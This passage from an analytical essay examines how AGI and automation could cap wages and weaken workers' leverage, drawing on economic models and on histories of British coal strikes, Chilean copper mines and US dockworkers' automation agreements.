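In Restrepo's model, the cap eventually stops falling. Each kind of work requires a minimum amount of compute that no algorithm can reduce, and compute always has other productive uses, so using it to replace a person always means giving up other output. Wages therefore stay above zero, but the model doesn't show how far above. That depends on technical limits that nobody has measured.

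Labour's share of income tends to zero anyway, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, but it need not be close to zero when AGI arrives. The share can be no larger than H/(Q + H). Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. At the lower brain figure, four billion workers perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations a second, about 40,000 times as many as the computers. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, compute would have to grow 40,000-fold before the formula ruled out a labour share above half. This is a rough calculation, because the estimate of world compute dates from 2023 and AI may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain.

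### Smooth and jagged transitions

How suddenly workers reach the cap depends on what is holding automation back. If AI developers already know how to automate a job but compute is too scarce to be worth using on it, firms automate the job gradually as compute accumulates. Workers move over time from tasks that take little compute to automate to tasks that take more, and their pay can fall for a while but never drops suddenly. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout this transition.

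If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a job, automation happens in jumps, because firms automate each task as soon as someone finds a method. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks remain can earn a large premium, because every firm wants work that only they can do. When the last of their tasks is automated, they have no other work to move to within their trade, and their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that can do the same work.

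A jagged transition gives bottleneck workers more bargaining power than a compute-limited one, but much less warning before their work is automated. Both kinds are probably under way in late 2026. AI agents are still expensive to run, so the price of compute may well be the obstacle for some office work. Robots still lack many manual skills, which cheaper chips alone would not fix. Thompson and colleagues also expect compute to hold back some tasks and missing capabilities to hold back others.

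Compute could remain an obstacle to automation for a long time. The yearly improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent in 2015–18, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. A 2024 analysis of computer vision found that for many tasks people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

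### Are workers better off under the cap?

Restrepo argues that AGI can't make workers poorer as a group. Suppose a small, representative group of people moved to a zone without AI and went back to producing things the old way, for the old wages. If those wages were higher than what the group had been adding to the AI economy, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so total wages must be at least as high as before. The table based on Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this, since the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Korinek and Suh call the return to that wage a collapse because it comes after the peak.

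The weakness in Restrepo's result is that it compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers have already gained from decades of partial automation. If wages are now close to the top of the curve, people could lose a lot and still be no worse off than in Restrepo's starting economy. Thompson and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo's result also covers only total wages, so particular trades can lose heavily.

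The no-AI zone would also have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is less optimistic, and guesses that there is a roughly one in three chance that wages will fall that far within 20 years. Korinek and Suh's work raises the same concern. When they add a resource that nobody can produce more of, growth stagnates and wages collapse.

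Other writers are more confident about wages than about labour's share of income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that, on the simplest assumptions, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, because people still gain from trading with a more productive partner. Wages can rise even as labour's share falls close to zero, if output grows much faster. Most people could then be richer than they are today while production depended very little on their work.

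### If some work always needs people

The cap applies only if compute can eventually do every task. Korinek and Suh also consider the case in which there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so some are always beyond the reach of machines. In that case, wages can rise forever if enough of the work lies among the very complex tasks. Otherwise they eventually collapse, even though automation is never complete.

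In their simulations, output and wages both keep growing at about the pace of the past century if machines automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period. If task complexity has a maximum that machines reach within 20 years, output grows much faster, but wages collapse near the end of that period. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large batch of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make human work scarce again. A sharp fall in wages would therefore not prove that people had permanently lost their economic value.

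The hopeful version assumes that human work can grow more complex without limit, but the brain's computing power is finite. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Lydia Nottingham credits the economist Phil Trammell with another objection, that high wages for the remaining work give firms a reason to automate it. Korinek and Suh's main model leaves out this pressure because it assumes automation advances at a fixed pace regardless of wages. The unlimited case is best read as describing a long period in which the limit is still far off.

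Even then, the gains may go to very few people. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, an ever smaller group of "superstar" workers earns ever higher wages while most others lose. The gains are also concentrated in work that people value because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay partly to see human struggle. In the slides for *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo argues that even an art form everyone considered infinitely valuable would support growing wages for only a few people.

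### Workers who train their replacements

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) treat automation as dependent on data rather than assuming that it advances on its own. In their model, doing a task produces data about it, such as recordings, documents and decisions, which machines use to get better at that task. Workers therefore help train their replacements just by doing their jobs.

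The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and η, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much machines gain from extra data. If η is 0.5, for example, doubling the data makes a machine about 41 per cent more productive. Machines eventually do all tasks when σ is no greater than 1/η. Since 1/η is always more than 1, this covers every case in which tasks are complements (σ < 1). When σ is below 1/η, wages rise at first and then stagnate.

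Complementarity helps the remaining workers in the short run, as in the O-ring example, but in this model stronger complementarity lowers their wages in the long run. When tasks are hard to swap for one another, the economy has to do more of the tasks machines are still bad at, which produces the data the machines lack. When tasks are easy enough to swap, the economy may rely on those that machines already do well and never automate the rest, so wages can keep growing. But if data from one task also helps machines with related tasks, and such links connect the whole economy, full automation follows however easy the tasks are to swap.

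In the version of the model with a fixed amount of capital, automation slows towards the end, and the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, a share of 10 per cent after ten years would still be 5 per cent after 20 years and 1 per cent after 100. Machines could do these last jobs, but people keep them because they are cheaper than the compute. People may therefore stay employed for a very long time with very little leverage.

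### Pay as a reward for effort

Complementarity can also lower wages for a reason unrelated to automation. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose manager sees only whether a project succeeds. Each worker can see whether the previous person made an effort, and the manager pays everyone just enough to stop them slacking. Each worker who slacks multiplies the chance of success by a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller number means the tasks are more complementary.

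If the project has an 80% chance of succeeding even when one person slacks, the last worker in the sequence needs a payment of five times the cost of the effort, because slacking would probably go unpunished. If that chance is 20%, 1.25 times the cost is enough, because slacking would probably make the project fail and the worker would lose the payment. The manager can therefore pay less when each worker matters more to the result.

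This model and the O-ring example concern different parts of a wage, so they don't contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues describe a rent much like the efficiency wages that Wright discussed. The workers in their model never bargain or threaten to stop work together.

Bringing in AI raises some wages in this model. In a team of three, the manager does best by randomly replacing the first or last worker with AI, and never the middle one, who can see what the first is doing. In an all-human team, a worker who sees the previous person slacking slacks too, so slacking spreads to everyone after that person. An AI in the last place makes an effort regardless. Slacking is then less likely to make the project fail, so the manager has to pay the first and middle workers more to prevent it. With the number at 0.8, the first worker's payment rises from about 2.05 to 2.78 times the cost of effort.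 The last worker's payment stays the same, but that worker gets fewer projects and so earns less overall.

### Competitive wages and the power to stop production

Most of these models assume competitive markets, where wages depend on the value one more worker adds, whereas a strike takes away a whole group of workers at once.

In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn the same wage and the same 10 per cent of income whether machines can do 90 per cent of tasks or all of them. But if every worker stops, output falls to zero at 90 per cent, because the remaining tasks are essential and no machine can do them. At 100 per cent, it falls by only a tenth. Workers therefore lose almost all of their power to stop production, and the wage and labour share figures don't show the loss.

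Organised workers may therefore win much more than the competitive wage while the employer still needs them for an essential task. They may even earn more than the cost of the compute that could replace them if the employer would need months to install and test it. Restrepo's cap depends on firms being able to switch to compute as soon as it is cheaper. In a dispute, the delay matters as much as the price, as in the earlier example of the factory with 1,000 technicians. An employer that expects a dispute can shorten the delay in advance by testing the replacement while people are still doing the work. Gans warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because workers may be contributing more while the firm's alternatives improve.

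## How miners lost power to other fuels, stockpiles and machines

In the early twentieth century, coal miners had more leverage than almost any other group of workers, because factories, railways and power stations all needed coal. They lost that leverage when buyers found other fuels and governments learned to keep the electricity on during strikes. Copper miners are still in a strong position, but their employers have begun to use driverless trucks.

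### Coal's narrow routes

In *Carbon democracy* (2009), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that the way coal moved helped workers win mass democracy. Most good coal came from a few districts, such as South Wales, the Ruhr and Appalachia. It travelled by rail and canal to ports, cities and power stations along routes that branched at each end but shared a single main channel. A strike at any junction on that channel could cut off everyone beyond it.

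Miners also worked with little supervision. In the traditional method, two miners dug their own section of the seam and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave to hold up the roof. They often went on strike, partly to defend this independence. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries.

Governments and employers recognised the threat that miners posed. After a wave of coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line on social policy and backed labour reforms. In 1918 Mackenzie King, an adviser to the Rockefeller family, warned that a sudden stoppage of mines and railways would paralyse a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. King later became prime minister of Canada and the architect of its welfare state. Mitchell concludes that this threat helped push industrialists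 and their political allies into accepting universal suffrage and welfare.

Miners' position at a chokepoint explains why they had an opportunity better than it explains what they gained from it. British miners lost their long dispute of 1926 even though other unions joined them in a general strike for nine days. Germany still had one of the world's largest coal industries in 1933, but this did little for its miners when the Nazi government abolished the country's unions and was ready to imprison their leaders.

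### Why oil was harder to stop

Producing oil takes fewer workers than producing coal for the same amount of energy, because underground pressure drives oil to the surface. Those workers stay above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumps replace the railwaymen who haul coal, and ships that burn oil need no stokers.

Oil is also much easier to send across oceans. According to Mitchell, about 15 per cent of coal crossed a border for much of the twentieth century, compared with 60 to 80 per cent of oil from the 1920s onwards. Tankers often left port without a final destination, so a company could redirect them if a strike closed one oilfield. Mitchell compares this network to an electricity grid, where the flow can switch to another path when one is blocked.

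After the Second World War, American planners helped build a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean, and Mitchell finds that they justified the steel and Marshall Plan money partly by the need to weaken Europe's coal miners. But price was probably a bigger reason for the switch away from coal. David Metz, a civil servant at the Department of Energy during the 1984–85 strike, describes in History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* how cheap Middle Eastern oil drew British industry away from coal in the 1950s and 1960s. Households moved to North Sea gas. British coal output almost halved in fifteen years, and buyers would have had good reason to switch even if miners had never gone on strike.

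### Strikes by oil workers

Oil networks still had chokepoints. In 1948 Iraqi workers shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk split into branches to Haifa and Tripoli. K3 also supplied petrol to the other pumping stations, so the strikers posted guards to stop the petrol from leaving. They held out for two weeks, until the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food. They then marched toward Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah and sent their leaders to prison.

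Iranian oil workers achieved far more in 1978–79. By the end of 1978, their strikes had almost stopped the country's oil exports. The strikes also helped bring down the Shah early the next year. Other producers made up part of the lost supply, but the world oil price still more than doubled.

The Iranian strikes are a serious problem for any claim that oil workers lack power. They fit Mitchell's argument better if it is about power over importing countries. The Shah's government depended on revenue from its own oilfields and could not replace them with another country's. A British power station could buy oil from another country at a higher price, so Iranian strikers could make the British poorer but could hardly bargain with the British government. British miners had been able to bargain with it because the power stations depended on their coal.

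### The British strikes of the 1970s

The National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) won its biggest victories in 1972 and 1974, after coal mining had shrunk. Households and much of industry had switched to other fuels, but power stations still relied mainly on coal, which generated more than 80 per cent of Britain's electricity into the early 1980s.

| | 1972 | 1974 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main issue | Pay | Pay | Pit closures |
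| Start | January | February, after a three-month overtime ban | March |
| Length | 7 weeks | 4 weeks | Almost 51 weeks |
| Support | Almost all pits | Almost all pits | About 60 of 170 pits still working to some degree after a few weeks |
| Electricity supply | Rationed | Rationed | No restrictions |
| Result | Large pay rise | Change of government and large pay rise | Return to work without a settlement |

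In both earlier strikes, the miners stopped work in winter and targeted the coal already at power stations or on its way to them. In February 1972 thousands of pickets and local engineering workers gathered at the Saltley coke depot in Birmingham, and the police closed its gates. The government had no substitute ready. On 25 February, with the strike almost over, an MP was still asking ministers how they would get imported coal and oil to the power stations, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 February 1972 vol 831 c393W* (1972).

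Two years later, pickets again targeted power-station stocks, according to *The Official History of Privatisation Vol II*. The government put much of industry on a three-day week to save electricity. Oil was a poor alternative that winter because its price had roughly quadrupled since the autumn. Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister, called an election to seek support for his policies and lost office.

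### The Ridley plan

In 1977, with the Conservatives in opposition, a party group chaired by the MP Nicholas Ridley wrote a plan for running and selling off the nationalised industries. The Nationalised Industries Policy Group's *Ridley Report* (1977) had a confidential annex on how to deal with strikes, which leaked to *The Economist* the following year. The historian John Saville (1985) quotes the magazine's summary of the measures for coal, which were to:

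- store as much coal as possible, especially at power stations
- prepare to import coal
- encourage haulage firms to recruit drivers who did not belong to a union
- equip all power stations to burn oil as well as coal.

The annex also recommended cutting off strikers' money and strengthening the police. Hyman (1985), in *Richard Hyman takes part in the post-mortem on the miners' strike*, quotes its advice that a future government fight in "a field they think could be won", such as the railways. In industries where a strike would cost too much, the government could have financial targets "rigged" to avoid a conflict.

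In terms of Nash's formula, coal stockpiles and oil raised the employer's outside option, and cuts to strikers' income lowered that of the workers. Margaret Thatcher's government started with strikers' income, passing a 1980 law that reduced the welfare payments they could claim for their families.

The physical preparations took longer. In February 1981 the government backed down over a list of pit closures when miners began to walk out. Over the next three summers, the Central Electricity Generating Board moved surplus coal from the pits, where it would be out of reach during a strike, to its power stations, and the government bore the extra cost. Officials could also disguise the purpose of a stockpile. A government paper in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation recommended presenting an increase in coal stocks before the winter as a natural consequence of the world oil crisis.

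The miners had dug this coal themselves. The recession had reduced demand, but high-cost pits kept producing because the union resisted closures, so there was plenty of surplus to move.

### What defeated the miners in 1984–85

Power stations held a record 34 million tonnes of coal in October 1983. Winter demand and an overtime ban had reduced this to 23 million by March 1984, when the strike began. Metz writes that these stocks would have lasted about six months in a complete strike if oil and nuclear power had generated as much electricity as possible. The government would have been comfortable for only about three months, since it would have had to ration electricity well before the coal ran out.

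The generating board's stocks lasted because many miners kept working. The NUM's rules required 55 per cent support in a national ballot before a national strike, but its leaders never held the ballot. In Nottinghamshire, one of the largest coalfields, 73 per cent voted against striking. Coal deliveries to the board rose from 300,000 tonnes a week in early April to 450,000 by the end of May and 650,000 by September. If deliveries rose steadily, about 10 million tonnes had arrived by the end of August. Stocks were then 15.5 million tonnes, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 October 1984 vol 65 c651W* (1984).

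Oil saved a similar amount of coal or more. A minister reported in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 March 1985 vol 75 c12* (1985) that oil supplied 44 per cent of public electricity from April to December 1984, measured by fuel used. Coal had previously supplied more than 80 per cent, so oil had supplied less than 20 per cent and its share rose by at least 24 percentage points. From March to August the power stations burned nearly 18 million tonnes of coal to produce at most 56 per cent of the electricity. At that rate, the additional oil saved at least 7.5 million tonnes of coal.

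These figures give a rough idea of how much each source of supply mattered, though they cover slightly different areas and months.

| What might have been different | Power-station coal at the end of August 1984 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5 million tonnes |
| No coal from working pits | About 5.5 million tonnes |
| No additional oil | At most 8 million tonnes |
| 10 million tonnes less in stock in March | About 5.5 million tonnes |
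| No coal from working pits and no additional oil | None |

With 5.5 million tonnes left and winter approaching, the government would have had to ration electricity or settle. No single measure was therefore enough to defeat the strike. The stockpile met demand in the first months, and the oil and the working pits then kept it from running out.

Burning more oil also depended on divisions between unions. Some oil-fired stations had stood idle since oil became expensive, and the generating board needed its staff to restart them. Jones's *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike* describes a plan to strip parts from a station in a strike-bound area to get others running. Leaders of the power workers' unions privately told the board's chairman that a victory for the NUM's left-wing leaders would undermine their moderate position. If the power workers' unions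 had called a strike, the oil-fired stations could not have replaced coal.

The effect of policing is the hardest to measure because it came mainly from protecting the supply of coal from working pits. Pickets closed some pits that had stayed open, and they would probably have closed more if police had not held them back. If pickets had cut deliveries by half, stocks at the end of August would have been about 10 million tonnes. Police also fought pickets at the Orgreave coking plant in June 1984, and the civil-rights organisation Liberty later accused the police of rioting there. Police tactics may have discouraged some strikers, but if Nottinghamshire had joined the strike, the police would have had little coal to protect, whatever their numbers.

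Metz thinks the miners would almost certainly have won if the strike had been solid and had started in the autumn. He may be slightly too confident, because the government had not used all its options. For example, the generating board imported no foreign coal during the strike, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 March 1985 vol 75 cc11-2* (1985). But dockworkers and railwaymen would have had to handle any imports, and in a united strike they might well have refused.

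Once the supply was safe, ministers used it to persuade strikers that waiting was pointless. On 29 December 1984 the energy secretary, Peter Walker, guaranteed that there would be no power cuts in 1985. According to Jones's *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat*, the government expected another 15,000 miners to give up the strike and timed the announcement for the greatest effect. By February more than half the union's members were not on strike, and on 3 March a delegate conference ordered a return to work.

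### What copper strikes win today

Copper supply now depends on a few very large mines, as Britain's electricity once depended on British coal. Escondida, run by the mining company BHP in northern Chile, produces about 5 per cent of the world's mined copper, according to The Northern Miner's *BHP and workers reach deal to end strike at Escondida* (2024). In the first half of 2024 it produced nearly a quarter of Chile's output. Its main union has 2,400 members, almost all in key operating jobs.

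That union struck for 44 days in 2017. The strike raised world copper prices and reduced Chile's GDP, but the workers went back under their old contract. The strike seems to have helped them later. When they walked out again in August 2024, BHP settled within a week. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *BHP’s quick strike fix sets tone for labor talks amid copper rally* (2024) attributed the quick settlement to constant fear of a repeat of the 2017 strike.

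Each worker received a bonus and an interest-free loan totalling about $34,000, up from an original offer of $28,900. The real gain was less than the $5,100 difference because workers have to repay the loan. Even counting the full difference, the increase cost BHP about $12 million for all 2,400 members. Escondida was producing about 3,400 tonnes of copper a day, worth about $30 million at $9,000 a tonne, so BHP had little reason to hold out for long.

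Escondida's supervisors won a similar increase in October 2026 without stopping work. BHP had offered each of them a bonus of 23.5 million pesos, but their union's president urged them to reject it and predicted that a strike would paralyse the mine (Vera, 2026, *Sindicato de Supervisores de Escondida tras oferta de bono de $23,5 millones*). The union, which represents about 1,020 people, set a strike for 14 October (Eastmoney, 2026, *Escondida劳资调解未达成协议 2号工会宣布10月14日启动罢工*). The two sides reached a preliminary deal that day (Jamasmie, 2026, *BHP averts strike at world’s biggest copper mine*). *Sindicato de Escondida aprueba oferta de BHP y evita la huelga* (Puranoticia, 2026) puts the final bonus at 28 million pesos, or about $28,400. That is 19 per cent above the earlier offer, compared with 18 per cent for the main union in 2024. The strike threat probably doesn't account for the whole increase,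 because employers who expect to bargain rarely open with their best offer.

Workers at Centinela, another Chilean copper mine, had less leverage. Two unions with 709 members struck from 7 to 18 October 2026, but they represented only 22 per cent of the mine's direct workforce, and the company kept operating. EconoTimes' *Minera Centinela Ends Copper Strike With 36-Month Union Deal* (2026) reports that they won better pay and benefits, though the company did not disclose the cost.

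The unions had predicted that output would fall by about half in November, according to La República's *Operarios de mina chilena Centinela mantienen huelga y advierten que impacto producción* (2026). This need not contradict the company's account, because a processing plant can run for a while on stockpiled ore. The unions also said labour inspectors had confirmed that strikers were illegally replaced, while the company said it had obeyed the law, according to El Ciudadano's *Luksic Mining Company Claims Legal Compliance Amid Illegal Replacement Allegations from Unions* (2026).

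Chile's big mines face 31 wage negotiations in 2027, which will be a larger test of miners' power. *Codelco Has 16 of 31 Chile Mine Wage Talks* (Lopez, 2026) cites a newspaper's judgement that a strike at Escondida is highly likely.

### Driverless trucks and remote control rooms

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock out of an open pit, so their drivers can stop the mine by staying home. A truck that runs day and night needs at least four drivers if they work 12-hour shifts for 14 days and then take 14 days off, so a mine with 100 trucks needs at least 400 drivers. If the trucks drive themselves and one controller can watch ten of them, the same rota needs 40 controllers.

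Although each controller could stop ten trucks, an employer could train 40 managers to take over from the controllers far more easily than it could find 400 drivers. Controllers also don't have to work at the mine. The mining company Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks in Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. A company with two such centres could move the work from one to the other during a strike, much as oil companies redirected tankers. Controllers in a distant city are also less likely to join a picket line at the mine.

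Other workers keep or gain leverage. Mechanics still have to repair the trucks, and crews still have to prepare explosives and maintain the roads in the pit. Driverless trucks also depend on a wireless network. In November 2026, less than a month after the Centinela strike, a driverless truck there lost communication and went over an edge in the pit, according to BioBioChile's *Camión autónomo se desbarranca tras perder comunicación en rajo de Minera Centinela* (2026). Technicians who maintain the network and supervisors who decide when it is safe to restart could become bottleneck workers.

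Driverless trucks may have helped Centinela keep running during the strike, but so may the 78 per cent of direct staff whom the two striking unions did not represent. Automation has the clearest effect on a strike when machines take over the jobs of the union most likely to stop work. A company could choose to automate those jobs first, just as the Ridley report recommended choosing where to fight.

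### From victory to defeat in eleven years

The miners led the Heath government to call an election in February 1974, but they lost to the Thatcher government in March 1985. Much of the eleven-year gap was political, because the Conservatives were out of office until 1979 and the new government was still not ready for a strike in 1981. Building the coal stockpile then took only three summers.

Those three years understate how long an employer would need to replace workers if it had no substitute ready. The oil-fired stations dated from when oil was cheap, and building them after 1981 would have taken much longer. The government needed little time because it already had the stations and could switch them on when needed, even though oil was too expensive for everyday use.

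The miners had won in seven weeks in 1972 and four in 1974. Preparation then allowed the government to survive a complete strike for about six months, but the 1984–85 strike lasted almost a year. If no miners had kept working, preparation would probably have delayed an NUM victory rather than prevented it.

The government kept preparing for strikes after it had won. The Cabinet Office's *Power Station Endurance* (2015), a briefing for Thatcher released three decades after it was written, covered the coal stocks needed to withstand another strike in the winter of 1986–87 and the recovery of the extra costs through higher electricity prices. In *Coal Stocks at Power Stations*, a minute released in 2016, Malcolm Rifkind assured Thatcher that oil and nuclear power would let Scotland manage almost indefinitely without coal deliveries. If he was right, even a united strike by Scottish miners could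 have lasted all winter without causing a power cut.

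## How dockworkers traded consent to automation for pay and guarantees

Britain's miners tried to stop their pits from closing and lost. American dockworkers faced a change at least as large when container shipping began in 1956, and after some resistance they accepted it in exchange for pay and guarantees. Employers agreed because dockworkers could strike or insist on old work rules that would have removed most of the new equipment's advantage.

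### Why containers needed fewer dockworkers

Before containers, dockworkers handled most general cargo piece by piece. They assembled sacks, crates and barrels into a load on the quay, a winch lifted the load aboard, and men in the hold stowed each item. Even after the unions agreed to smaller gangs in 1960, loading a ship by hand on the US West Coast required at least 12 men at each hatch, plus a gang boss in some ports.

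Workers at a factory or warehouse pack goods into a container, and a crane lifts the whole container onto the ship. Nobody at the port handles the goods inside, so much of the work moved inland, often to people outside the dockworkers' unions.

Air Freight News reports figures from Lincoln Fairley's history of the West Coast docks. Between 1960 and 1970, container traffic rose from 494,000 tons to 8.74 million, while registered membership of the ILWU, the West Coast dockworkers' union, fell from 16,002 to 14,381. Container tonnage per member rose about twentyfold, from 31 tons to 608. This increase exaggerates the gain in productivity, because in 1960 members spent most of their time handling loose cargo, some of which later travelled in containers.

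### The 1960 agreement on the West Coast

The ILWU and the employers settled their terms in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers won the right to change methods of work, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. If a dispute arose, everyone had to keep working as directed during arbitration, unless health or safety was truly at risk.

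In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The total of $29 million came to about $1,800 for each registered member. The fund covered retirement and other benefits, and it guaranteed members a minimum amount of weekly pay if the new methods reduced their hours. The guarantee had several limits:

- It covered only men who were already fully registered in 1960.
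- It did not apply if hours fell because of an economic downturn.
- If the fund ran short, payments would shrink in proportion.
- A stoppage that broke the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The fund was worth about 15 per cent of that, although members also received wage increases. Under Nash's formula, two equally strong sides would split the gain from a deal equally. But the gain from this deal was less than $200 million if employers could eventually have brought in much of the new equipment without it. The union's leaders seem to have expected that employers could. They believed they could obstruct new methods for only so long before a showdown, and they had few allies in the wider labour movement.

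The members also gave up less than the industry gained, because most of the lost jobs would have gone to people who had not yet joined. The workforce shrank as older men retired, and Fairley found that no one had been laid off by 1979. Future dockworkers have no say in such an offer, because the union members who vote on it are the people who will receive the money.

Even after the agreement, 15,000 dockworkers shut ports along the whole West Coast in 1971, largely over job security. It was the first such shutdown in 23 years. The current contract still guarantees a weekly income to eligible registered workers who cannot find full-time work, including those affected by new technology, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025).

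### Guaranteed incomes and royalties in the East

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, resisted containers more strongly. Marc Levinson, a historian of container shipping, writes that the union eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours because of containers. A tax on containers was still funding this income in New York in 2005, almost half a century after the first container voyage.

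The ILA also won container royalties, which shipping companies pay on each ton of container cargo that its members have not packed or unpacked. The union's current *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for employers, lists a royalty of $1 a ton from 1960 and others from 1971 and 1977. Two later additions bring the full rate to $5.35 a ton. Workers receive $2 of this as extra pay, and most of the rest goes to health care.

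The ports under this contract handled 179.8 million tons in 2024, according to USMX's *2024 Annual Report*. If shipping companies paid the full rate on all of it, the $2 share would bring in about $360 million, or about $15,000 for each of the 24,000 container workers counted in FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

Royalties depend on cargo, so they do not fall when employers need fewer workers. If a port handled the same tonnage with half as many people, each could receive twice as much. The union's income is protected in a similar way, because it takes 10 per cent of royalties in dues but only 0.9 per cent of ordinary pay, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. A full-time worker on $54 an hour would pay about $970 a year in dues on wages and $1,500 on a $15,000 royalty. Since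 the royalty dues would not shrink with the workforce, the union could lose many members and keep more than half of its dues income.

Inflation has been a bigger threat to the royalties than automation. The original royalty is still $1 a ton, which buys roughly a tenth of what it did in 1960. Growing traffic has hidden much of that loss.

### British ports and Rotterdam

British dockers got their guarantee from the state. Under the National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947, employers in the ports it covered could hire only registered dockers. Boards with equal numbers of union and employer representatives controlled hiring and dismissal. From the early 1970s, registered dockers had something close to a job for life.

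But the scheme did not cover Felixstowe, which was a minor harbour in 1947 and grew into Britain's largest container port. Shipping companies could avoid the scheme's rules by using Felixstowe, and each ship that moved there made a strike by registered dockers less damaging.

In April 1989 the Thatcher government announced that it would abolish the scheme, which by then covered only about 9,400 dockers, and offered up to £35,000 to those who lost their jobs. The dockers' union went on strike in July, after Parliament had passed the law, and the strike collapsed after about three weeks. American employers had paid for their dockworkers' consent, but in Britain the government removed the need for it by abolishing the scheme.

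Rotterdam's dockworkers had more limited success. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) describes how they stopped the port for 24 hours in January 2016 to protest against plans for more automation. Rotterdam handled more than 13 per cent of the containers passing through European Union ports. After further strikes, the dockworkers accepted a deal in July that let the plans go ahead and guaranteed jobs for about four years, into 2020. The port had opened its first automated container terminal in 1993, according to Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, so employers there already knew the technology worked.

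Parker argues that a union whose members all do similar work will usually oppose automating it, because all of them could lose their jobs and few would share the benefits. New York's newspaper typesetters, for example, held off automation for more than a decade. A union with many occupations is more likely to accept automation, since most of its members keep their jobs and may gain from a more profitable employer. The ILWU's 1960 agreement seems to contradict this, but Parker allows an exception for unions whose members mostly expect to stay employed. A guarantee for existing members creates that expectation, so employers can use one to win over a union that would otherwise resist.

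### The 2024 strike on the East and Gulf coasts

The ILA's contract expired on 30 September 2024, and its members walked out at 14 ports just after midnight in their first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned after three days with a tentative deal on pay but none on automation. The two sides extended the old contract until 15 January and deferred the raises until they had completed the full contract. The union had therefore settled the size of the pay rise and could still threaten a second strike over automation, the harder issue.

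The strike began five weeks before a presidential election, which helped the dockworkers. USMX complained that both the outgoing and incoming administrations pressed it to settle. The shipping lines, which made the final decision for employers, also had a lot to lose. *What Price for Labor Peace on the Docks?* (Bowman, 2025) quotes one terminal executive who said that shipping lines "control the vote" among employers and another who warned that a dock stoppage carried "the risk of shutting down a global network".

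Top pay will rise by 62 per cent over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour. It reached $54 in October 2026. Just before the strike, the employers had offered a rise of nearly 50 per cent, which would have brought top pay to about $58.50. By striking for three days without pay, members won roughly another $4.50 an hour by the end of the contract. Some of the increase made up for high inflation under the previous deal, when ILA wages fell behind those on the West Coast. Fortune (2025) reports that nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved the contract.

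The terms on automation are more mixed than the pay rise.

| Technology | Protection for workers | Freedom for employers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and equipment | Banned until 30 September 2030 if "devoid of human interaction" | May use equipment with some human involvement |
| Cranes that load and unload ships | No remote operation | May propose other new technology for them |
| New semi-automated cranes in the storage yard | At least one operator per crane while ship and truck work overlap | May run them remotely and negotiate staffing for ship work alone |
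| Other new technology | Employers must negotiate staffing before they use it | May go to arbitration if talks fail |

The contract requires one operator per semi-automated yard crane only when ships and trucks need service at the same time, though news reports described the rule as one added job per crane. A port that adds cranes still has to add operators for its busiest hours. Before the rule, managers at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, could assign several cranes to one remote operator, much as one controller can watch ten driverless mine trucks.

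*International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) President Harold J. Daggett 2026 Labor Day Message* calls these protections "ironclad", but they are weaker for technology that still involves people. Local talks can last 120 days, after which a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute and the two sides have another 30 to take it to arbitration. The arbitrator's decision is final. An employer may therefore have to wait six months or more and pay for extra staff, but the union cannot veto the technology. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025) cites reports that employers gained more freedom to modernise and concessions on absenteeism.

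The deal has also made dock labour more expensive. Daggett put its value at about $35 billion over six years, nearly twice that of the previous contract. At 2024 traffic levels, this comes to about $32 a ton. Employers will have much more to gain from replacing workers in 2030 than they did in 2024.

### How automated terminals compare

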